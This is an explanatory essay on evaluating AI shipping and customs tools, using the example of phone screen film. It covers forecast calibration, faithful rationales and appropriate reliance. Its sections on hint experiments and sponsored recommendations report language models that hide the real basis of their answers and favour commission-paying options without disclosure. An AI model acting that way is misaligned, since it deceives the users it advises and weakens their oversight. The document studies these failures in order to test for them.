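An owner needs a record of past forecasts and final invoices to judge a 90% range, because a single invoice inside or outside it proves nothing. If 45 of the last 50 invoices fell inside their ranges, the coverage matches the promised 90%, but if only 38 did, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. A record of ten invoices is much weaker evidence, since even an accurate tool's ranges would capture eight or fewer about a quarter of the time.

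Coverage is easy to inflate by widening the ranges, since a range from $0 to $5,000 would contain every invoice. The record should therefore also show the average width of the ranges and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. For the film, it might read: "Last 50 ocean shipments: 44 bills inside the range, average range $290 wide, bills $25 above forecast on average." The owner could then add $25 to the next forecast.

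Even when each forecast is unbiased, a tool that picks the option with the lowest forecast cost will tend to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. To account for this, the tool should measure its errors on the shipments that customers booked on its recommendation, rather than on every quote it collected.

The record should also keep each kind of cost separate, because different errors need different fixes. A $115 error from a wrong weight requires better measurements, while a $90 error from a new surcharge requires an updated price list. Duty forecasts take longer to check than freight forecasts because CBP usually settles the final amount about 314 days after entry, a step called liquidation, and can ask for more duty before then. If a tool marks its duty forecast as correct on the day the film arrives, it has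 only compared the forecast with the customs declaration, which may have been based on the same calculation.

A tool can also use the record to adjust its ranges. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, 2021) describes a method that raises the target coverage after each miss and lowers it slightly after each hit. With a typical setting, a miss would raise the target from 90% to 90.9%, and a hit would lower it to 89.9%. Over a long run, this brings actual coverage close to 90% even when conditions change. The method adjusts only after invoices arrive, so the first customers to face a new surcharge still get the old range.

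## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An owner can check a cost forecast against the invoice, but no later document shows why the tool chose a particular container, so the owner has only the tool's rationale to go on. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the recommendation, and an explanation can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a tool suggests tariff code 3926.90 because it gave that code to the last phone film it handled, but its rationale cites the film's light adhesive. The code and the argument may both be right. But if the firm switches to a film with a strong adhesive, the owner will expect the tool to take the change into account, and it will suggest 3926.90 again.

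### Where the reasons come from

Some rationales record the calculation used to choose the recommendation. For the film, the record would show the $620 quote, the $100 expected cost of delay, the $1,150 price of air freight and the rule of choosing the lowest total. If the software always recommends the option the calculation ranks first, the record must be faithful, and the owner can redo the arithmetic. The record doesn't guarantee that the one-in-three risk of delay is accurate, or that the tool got quotes from every suitable carrier.

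A calculation can settle less of a customs code. Software can compare the width of a roll with the tariff's 20 cm limit, but deciding whether a film is "permanently tacky" takes judgement. Even the six-stage classification system described earlier leaves such judgements to a language model. The system records each stage's output, but not what led the model to produce it.

Other rationales come from the text that a language model writes before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates its answer from both the prompt and this text, so the reasoning can shape the answer. But the answer can also come straight from the prompt, a shortcut that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts with the path through the reasoning. A model could work out the cost of delay correctly and still pick a carrier because its name is familiar. It could compare four headings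 and still choose 3919.90 because the supplier put that code in the product description.

A justification written afterwards gives the least assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones. The software gives a language model the finished recommendation and prompts it for reasons. If the model also receives the calculation record, it can summarise that record, and the software can check that the figures match. Without the record, the model can only write something plausible, like the false prerequisite in the degree-plan example. Even this text has some use for a customs code, because the right code depends on the product and the tariff, not on how the tool found it, so a broker can judge the argument on its merits. A carrier choice has no such outside standard, so the text is of little use without the record.

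A chat window can present a reason in the same confident prose whether it was calculated, written before the choice or written after it. The tool should therefore label each reason with its type.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

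In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models' stated reasons are the real ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was "A". These cues cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

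Later models write much longer reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of them by putting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an owner can't take length as a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

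Young repeated the test on 12 models released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A model's developer and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The average was 53.9% for hints that suggested an answer, which most resemble a supplier's suggested code.

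A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. Part of it may reflect length, since a short answer is less likely to contain any given word. Either way, a shipping tool that shows only the final answer would usually leave out any mention of the hint. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

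The type of hint can matter even more than the model. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern held for customs codes, a tool would rarely mention that it had copied a supplier's code when the code was right. The owner would believe that the tool had classified the film independently, and might then trust it to classify a product for which the supplier had suggested no code.

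The problem also appears outside artificial tests that plant hints in exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and defending each with a different argument. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

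### When reasoning text is good evidence

In the hint experiments, a model can take the answer from the hint without working anything out, but on a problem with several steps, it may need its written reasoning to hold the intermediate results. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

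*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one reasoning step at a time and counted how often the answer changed. For most general-purpose models, it changed less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions. Grok-4's reasoning mode scored lower than its ordinary mode when judging whether a text was positive or negative, so reasoning text alone doesn't show that a model relied on it.

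A landed-cost forecast is closer to the multi-step tasks. If the reasoning calculates air freight using 180 kg instead of 200 kg, the total probably contains the same mistake, and an owner who reads the steps can find it. Choosing a customs code may be more like the medical exam, where a model can recall an answer and then add the reasoning. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile in both cases. Baker and colleagues argue, in Young's summary, that reasoning text can help a person monitor a model even when it does not exactly match the model's internal workings.

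An explanation can omit a reason even when every step it states is necessary. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs models to avoid two separate failures: stating something that was not part of the real reasoning, and omitting something that affected the answer. A shipping tool could need every line of its cost calculation to narrow the list to two carriers, then choose between them based on a commission that its explanation omits.

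### Tests for developers and buyers

The simplest test is to change one input and see whether the recommendation and the reason change together.

| Recommendation | Stated reason | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The reason is probably real |
| Changes | Leaves out the changed input | The rationale omits something that mattered |
| Stays the same | Changes | Both reasons support the same choice, or the tool fits reasons to a fixed choice |
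| Stays the same | Stays the same | The input didn't matter here, or the tool ignored it |

The change has to be large enough to alter which option is cheaper. Raising the container quote from $620 to $700 should change the figures in the rationale but not the recommendation, because air would still cost $350 more. Raising it to $1,100 brings the container's expected cost to $1,200, above the cost of air, so the tool should switch to air. If it still recommends the container "because it is cheaper", cost was not the real reason.

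A tester can also swap the names of two carriers without changing their prices or delivery records. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested three commercial language models on skincare products and found that the models recommended well-known brands 100% of the time when all specifications were equal. A competitor's lead of less than a tenth of a star in its rating was enough to remove the preference. If carriers' names have a similar effect, it would mostly show up when the carriers are otherwise closely matched.

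For customs codes, a developer can remove a cited rule from the material the tool searches and run the classification again. If the code stays the same, the rule may not have affected the choice, another rule may support the same code, or the model may have learned the rule in training. Altering the rule in a test copy gives a clearer result. If the copy lowers the limit for narrow rolls from 20 cm to 10 cm, a tool that applies the text will move a 15 cm roll to a different subheading.

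The third test asks the same question in other words. "Is air cheaper overall than the container?" and "Is the container cheaper overall than air?" should get opposite answers unless the costs are equal. Reordering the quotes should not change the answer. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the tester should run each version about 20 times. If the model recommends the container in 17 runs with the original wording and 16 with the new wording, the difference is probably chance.

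A buyer can run the first and third tests through the tool's ordinary screens. If the tool fails repeatedly, the owner shouldn't rely on its rationale. Passing is weaker evidence, because these tests can measure whether a model's outputs are consistent without showing how it works inside. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats this criticism from Parcalabescu and Frank.

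### Removing "self-adhesive" from the film

Suppose the Columbus owner enters "self-adhesive TPU film for phone screens, cut to shape with rounded corners", and the tool suggests 3919.90 because the film is self-adhesive. The owner deletes "self-adhesive" and tries again.

The best response is a question about whether the film has an adhesive. Changing the code to 3926.90 would also fit the original reason. If the tool keeps 3919.90 and still describes the film as self-adhesive, it has assumed the adhesive from the type of product, as the six-stage system seems to have done. The reason may then be faithful, but the fact behind it has no source. If the tool keeps 3919.90 and gives a new reason, that the heading covers plastic film, the adhesive probably never decided the code. The new reason is also wrong, because heading 3919 covers only self-adhesive goods.

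The test works differently if the tool first recommends 3926.90 and gives the light adhesive as its reason. Deleting the mention of the adhesive should not change the code, since CBP has also put protectors that cling by static electricity under 3926.90. But the stated reason should change, because the tool no longer has any information about an adhesive. Someone who compared only the codes would wrongly conclude that the tool had ignored the deletion.

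Deleting a word leaves a fact unknown, so the owner should also try two descriptions that state it differently, such as "no adhesive, clings by static" and "stays tacky and sticks firmly to glass, painted metal and wood without wetting". Under CBP's test, the first description points to 3926.90 and the second to 3919.90. A tool that gives the same code for both isn't applying that test, even if its rationale mentions adhesives.

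### Commissions, resold postage and in-house carriers

A shipping tool may leave out a reason for its recommendation because that reason concerns the vendor's income. For example, the vendor may earn a commission from a carrier on each booking, buy postage at a bulk discount and resell it at a higher price, or own one of the carriers the tool ranks.

Suppose a second container service has the same sailing dates and delivery record as the first, but quotes $650 instead of $620 and pays the tool's vendor a $40 commission. If the tool recommends it, the Columbus firm pays $30 more. The explanation "Arrives on day 32 and costs $500 less than air" would be accurate but would not reveal the commission to the owner. Asking "why not the $620 service?" would expose the problem if the tool still listed that service. If the vendor had removed the cheaper service before the comparison began, even a complete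 record of the calculation would not show it.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar conflict with 23 language models acting as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

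In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so an owner who checked every fact in such a rationale would find nothing wrong with it.

Telling the models to serve only the customer made most of them less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. A vendor that promises its AI "always puts the customer first" should therefore have test results to support the promise. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

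*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight, that rate fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. The table may account for only part of the drop, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rate for the ten models to 2.4%.

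The Columbus owner could ask the tool for a table of every available service, with the expected cost of delay included, and then ask for the lowest total. This would reveal the extra $30 for the second container service, if the tool still had the $620 quote. Asking only for the cheapest service would turn up the $480 one, which arrives after the deadline.

The size of a commission may not show how much it biases the recommendations, so an owner can't assume that a small one has little influence. When Maier and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most seven percentage points, while differences in the user's wealth changed it by about 80 points. This evidence comes from one old model.

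### Does disclosing the conflict help?

Experiments with human advisers suggest that just telling the owner about the commission can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. People did not discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they felt that the warning justified it.

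The same researchers found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side is one remedy for these effects. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers have reputations to protect, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition would help less with shipping tools if owners can't tell that a recommendation cost them an extra $30.

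Some experiments find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A user who reads a rationale favouring one of two similar carriers has no such clear sign of deliberate deception.

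The effect of disclosure on advisers may not carry over to a language model, because software has no conscience to ease, although disclosure could still affect the people who set a vendor's ranking rules. The failure to discount biased advice seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on the person receiving the advice. A disclosure such as "We may receive compensation from partners" gives the owner no way to correct for the bias, while "We earn $40 if you book this service, and the same sailing costs $30 less with another carrier" lets the owner do so because it includes the cheaper alternative.

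The European Union already requires some disclosure of this kind. Under the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, a platform on which businesses sell to consumers must publish the main factors behind its rankings, explain how paying can affect them, and describe any special treatment of its own offers. These rules protect the sellers, so a shop that sells film on a marketplace can find out how the marketplace ranks its listings. But a firm that buys transport through a freight platform is a business customer, and the regulation generally gives it no right to the ranking criteria.

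Even that protection may shrink, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, relies on the regulation's definitions, so lawmakers would have to amend that act too. The Council of the EU's presidency note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (June 2026) describes a compromise that would keep "relevant provisions" and review them every three years, but it does not specify whether these include the ranking rules. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker*, last updated on 24 July 2026, lists 22 October for the Council's position and 10 November for a parliamentary committee vote, but no final adoption. The 2019 rules continue to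 apply until a repeal takes effect.

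## Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

Even if a tool gave its real reasons and disclosed every commission, the Columbus owner could still accept a wrong customs code. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness as only one test of an explanation, along with whether people find it plausible and whether it helps them reach their goal. For a shipping tool, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In many experiments, explanations have instead led people to accept more advice of both kinds.

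### Measuring reliance

A simple measure is how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that this includes cases where the person already agreed with the advice. If the owner had already decided to send the film by sea, accepting the tool's recommendation to do so doesn't show that the owner can tell good advice from bad. Their method therefore has people decide alone, see the advice and decide again. It counts only the decisions where the person and the tool disagreed at first and one of them was right.

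This gives two scores, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as follows:

Relative AI reliance: RAIR = Σ CAIR ÷ Σ CA

Relative self-reliance: RSR = Σ CSR ÷ Σ IA

Each sum runs over all of a person's decisions. CA counts the decisions where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and CAIR counts how many of those the person then got right. IA counts the decisions where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and CSR counts how many of those the person still got right. A person with perfect judgement scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the tool scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, so both scores are needed.

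Suppose an owner chooses between air and sea for 100 shipments before seeing a tool's advice. For 40 shipments, the owner is wrong and the tool is right. The owner switches to the tool's choice in 30 of these, so RAIR is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. For another 10, the owner is right and the tool is wrong. The owner keeps the original choice in 4 of these, so RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The other 50 shipments don't count because the owner and the tool agreed.

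These scores work better for choosing carriers than for choosing customs codes, because an owner who has no idea which code applies has no first answer to keep or change. A researcher could instead ask the owner about a fact, such as whether the film sticks firmly, and see whether the owner keeps a correct answer when the tool assumes the opposite.

### How more right decisions can mean fewer caught errors

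In this invented example, a tool makes 100 recommendations and 85 are right. Without explanations, users accept 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. The example assumes that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and that rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one.

| Outcome per 100 recommendations | Without explanations | With explanations |
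|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 59.5 | 76.5 |
| Right advice rejected | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions** | **65.5** | **79.5** |

With explanations, users needlessly reject 17 fewer correct recommendations but accept three more wrong ones, which halves the number of errors they catch. The vendor could honestly advertise the net gain of 14 correct decisions. But explanations do more harm than good if accepting an error costs more than about 5.7 times (17 ÷ 3) as much as a needless rejection.

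Explanations would save money on carrier choices, where following wrong advice may cost about as much as rejecting correct advice. The Columbus firm loses $430 if it follows a wrong recommendation to ship by air, and the same amount if it rejects a correct recommendation to use the container.

Accepting a wrong customs code can cost far more than rejecting a correct one, because an owner who doubts a code can ask a broker. Suppose the broker charges $150 per question and is always right. Explanations cut questions to the broker from 31.5 to 11.5, which saves $3,000, but three more wrong codes get through. The firm loses overall if each wrong code costs more than $1,000. In the earlier example, a year of orders under a code with too low a duty rate left $3,600 unpaid, which the firm cannot collect from customers who have already bought the film.

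This is a weak argument for hiding explanations. If a wrong code costs more than about $1,140, the firm does best to send all 100 codes to the broker.

The benefit is also smaller when the tool is less accurate. The GPT-5 agent in Yang and colleagues' customs test chose the right eight-digit code for 52.4% of products. At that accuracy, and with the same acceptance rates, explanations would raise correct decisions from about 56 to 57 in 100, but people would catch fewer than ten errors instead of 19.

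### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

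| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

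People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often matched people's first guess.

Participants rated justifications almost the same whether the explained answer was right or wrong, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. When the answer was wrong, explanations also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. An owner who finds a rationale satisfying may therefore be less likely to call a broker, even when the customs code is wrong.

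The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. A customs tool might cite sources less well, because it can link to a real heading but omit the note that determines whether the heading applies.

People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. The researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference. A similar contradiction in a shipping tool would be the words "air is cheaper" above a table listing air at $1,150 and the container at $720.

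Pricing used cars is closer to a shipping decision. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

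People who saw only the overall verdict followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With everything on screen, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time but overrode wrong advice only 35.4% of the time. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

This resembles the invented case. With the fuller display, users made 7.2 fewer needless rejections per 100 decisions but accepted two more errors. The display therefore does more harm than good if accepting an error is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. That ratio is rough, because the differences in how often the four groups overrode wrong advice could be due to chance.

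The separate verdicts influenced participants when they agreed with each other. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement between the photos and the specifications made the advice no more likely to be right, but participants treated it as confirmation. A customs tool could mislead an owner in the same way by reporting that the supplier's description and the product photo both point to 3919.90. The code depends on how firmly the film sticks, and neither source shows this, so their agreement is not evidence that the code is right.

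Some experiments have found a benefit without this drawback. Mishra and colleagues report that in a 200-person experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, feature-importance explanations led people to adopt more right advice without making them worse at overriding wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of this kind of explanation for individual predictions. Two found that it helped, two found that it did harm, and one found that it made no difference.

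### Asking questions and seeing examples

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that letting people question a tool was less safe than giving them a fixed explanation. The study's 306 participants assessed ten loan applications. For each one, they decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and decided again.

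One group received no explanation. The others could explore explanations on a dashboard, in a chat with set questions, in a similar chat that referred to their own reasons, or in open conversation with an agent built on GPT-4.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
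| Chat that used people's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Open conversation with GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

Every group with explanations was much worse than the group without them at keeping a right answer when the recommendation was wrong. People who used the open conversation did worst, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations. They also understood less well which facts mattered most to the AI system than people who used the other explanations. Only the chat with set questions clearly improved RAIR, the rate at which people switched from a wrong answer to a right recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

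Each person saw about three wrong recommendations, so each RSR score rests on very few decisions, but the difference between the groups was large enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which the agent's fluent answers may have strengthened.

This result is a warning for any tool that invites questions such as "why not air?" The explanations in the loan study included what-if answers and the smallest change to an application that would reverse the recommendation, but these described the AI system. Someone who learns that a higher income would have changed its recommendation still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. The film's break-even point of $318 per late day is more useful because the owner can compare it with the firm's own sales.

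Examples can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples improved RAIR compared with feature-importance explanations, but lowered RSR by an estimated 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Earlier customs rulings, like those the Korean system shows to customs experts, are examples of this kind.

### Warnings, confidence and known weak spots

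A vendor can easily add a general warning, but Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found weaker and more mixed evidence for such warnings than for other measures. In one of the 18 studies they reviewed, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

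An owner who sees "please verify this code" under every suggestion can't tell which codes are doubtful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Participants worked on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

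Explanations that show how confident the model is look more promising. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to overestimate how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. This benefit depends on the models' confidence being a good guide to accuracy.

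Highlighting can direct attention to the doubtful part of an answer. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people research cars with an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. Blanchard and colleagues note that people reported a more satisfying experience with the language model even when their decisions were less accurate. In a further experiment, colour-coding answers by the model's confidence helped people notice mistakes. A customs tool could more simply mark the facts it had inferred. If "self-adhesive" appeared in amber with the label "assumed, not in the supplier's description", the owner would know what to check.

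Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a tool's errors are random, a person cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, and should follow all of them if the tool is better on average. People can look for a pattern in systematic errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, in tests with fake reviews, satellite images and photos of birds. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the descriptions helped people check for errors and rely on the system more appropriately in all three areas.

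At least some customs errors seem systematic, such as assuming a product's adhesive from the type of product. A vendor could warn owners that its tool often gets the code wrong when the code depends on how strong an adhesive is. To write this warning, the vendor would first have to collect and analyse the tool's errors, which is more work than adding a disclaimer. The warning could also go out of date when the vendor changes the model.

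### Why easy checks matter

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they might gain from it, which would help explain these results. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, for example by drawing the route, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations helped less when checking them took as much effort as solving the maze. A larger reward for being right also affected how much people relied on wrong advice.

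Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice, and that most explanations don't allow this. Someone can confirm a route through a maze by following the line drawn on it, but a list of the factors behind a delay forecast doesn't prove that the forecast is right.

Most of Kim and colleagues' results fit this argument. A contradiction inside an explanation takes almost no effort to check, and it reduced reliance on wrong answers. Sources take more effort, and people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases where they had the option. But agreement with wrong answers fell by ten percentage points when sources came without an explanation. Checking could explain the whole drop if a little over a third of the people who opened a source changed their answer. Explanations without sources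 gave people more to read without anything outside the model to check it against.

People look at evidence far more often when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were right. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page, then choose to use the verdict or do more research. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

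People used the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Written explanations, whether they justified the verdict or described the model's uncertainty, did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But the explanations seemed to replace some of the checking. People opened all the documents 83% of the time in the group without written explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them.

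This is encouraging, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. Doing more research also cost the participants nothing, while the Columbus owner might have to pay a broker. The researchers told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, but an owner has no such assurance about a supplier's product listing.

The used-car experiment fits the argument less well. Participants could see each car's photos and specifications and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, but explanations based on that material still did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Perhaps a dent is easy to see in a photo, but its effect on the price is hard to judge. A customs rationale can have the same problem if it states a fact correctly but leaves the owner to judge its legal effect.

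People also have to read an explanation before it can help them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

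The 87% figure probably overstates the neglect, because in the case with the hidden instruction the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the system agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, close to the system's 73%, so even a quick look at the advice was useful.

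A shop owner who has no opinion about a customs code won't be surprised by the tool's suggestion, and may skip the explanation, as people did when the AI system agreed with them. Asking owners for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the advice. Spillner and colleagues report that in 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than an ordinary explanation did, but participants liked them less. A vendor that judges its screens by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the step that most helps users catch errors.

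For the screen film, the owner can most easily check the measurements, the arithmetic, the value of a late day and the strength of the adhesive. Reading the Explanatory Notes to heading 3919 takes longer, and the owner may still misunderstand them. If the verification-cost argument is right, a rationale that states the facts clearly should help the owner catch factual errors, while a longer legal argument may only make a wrong code more convincing.

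### What reviews of many experiments found

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and combinations tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

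People can benefit from AI advice and still do worse than the tool alone. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time may improve to 70% with a tool that is right 80% of the time. When choosing carriers, an owner who knows the firm's sales may still have an advantage over the tool. Most owners choosing customs codes alone could not beat even a mediocre tool, so they need a way to identify doubtful codes and send them to someone more accurate than the tool.

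Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which found that AI predictions improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. The average effect of explanations could be zero even if some helped and others did harm.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) found mixed results in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The interventions tested, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. This count gives small, noisy experiments the same weight as large ones, but it still makes it hard for a vendor to claim that explanations generally prevent mistakes.

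Vendors may prefer to measure trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of AI that does not generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This modest correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust and doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI system more were more likely to follow its verdicts and use its explanations, and less likely to use the evidence.

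### How far the experiments are from shipping and customs

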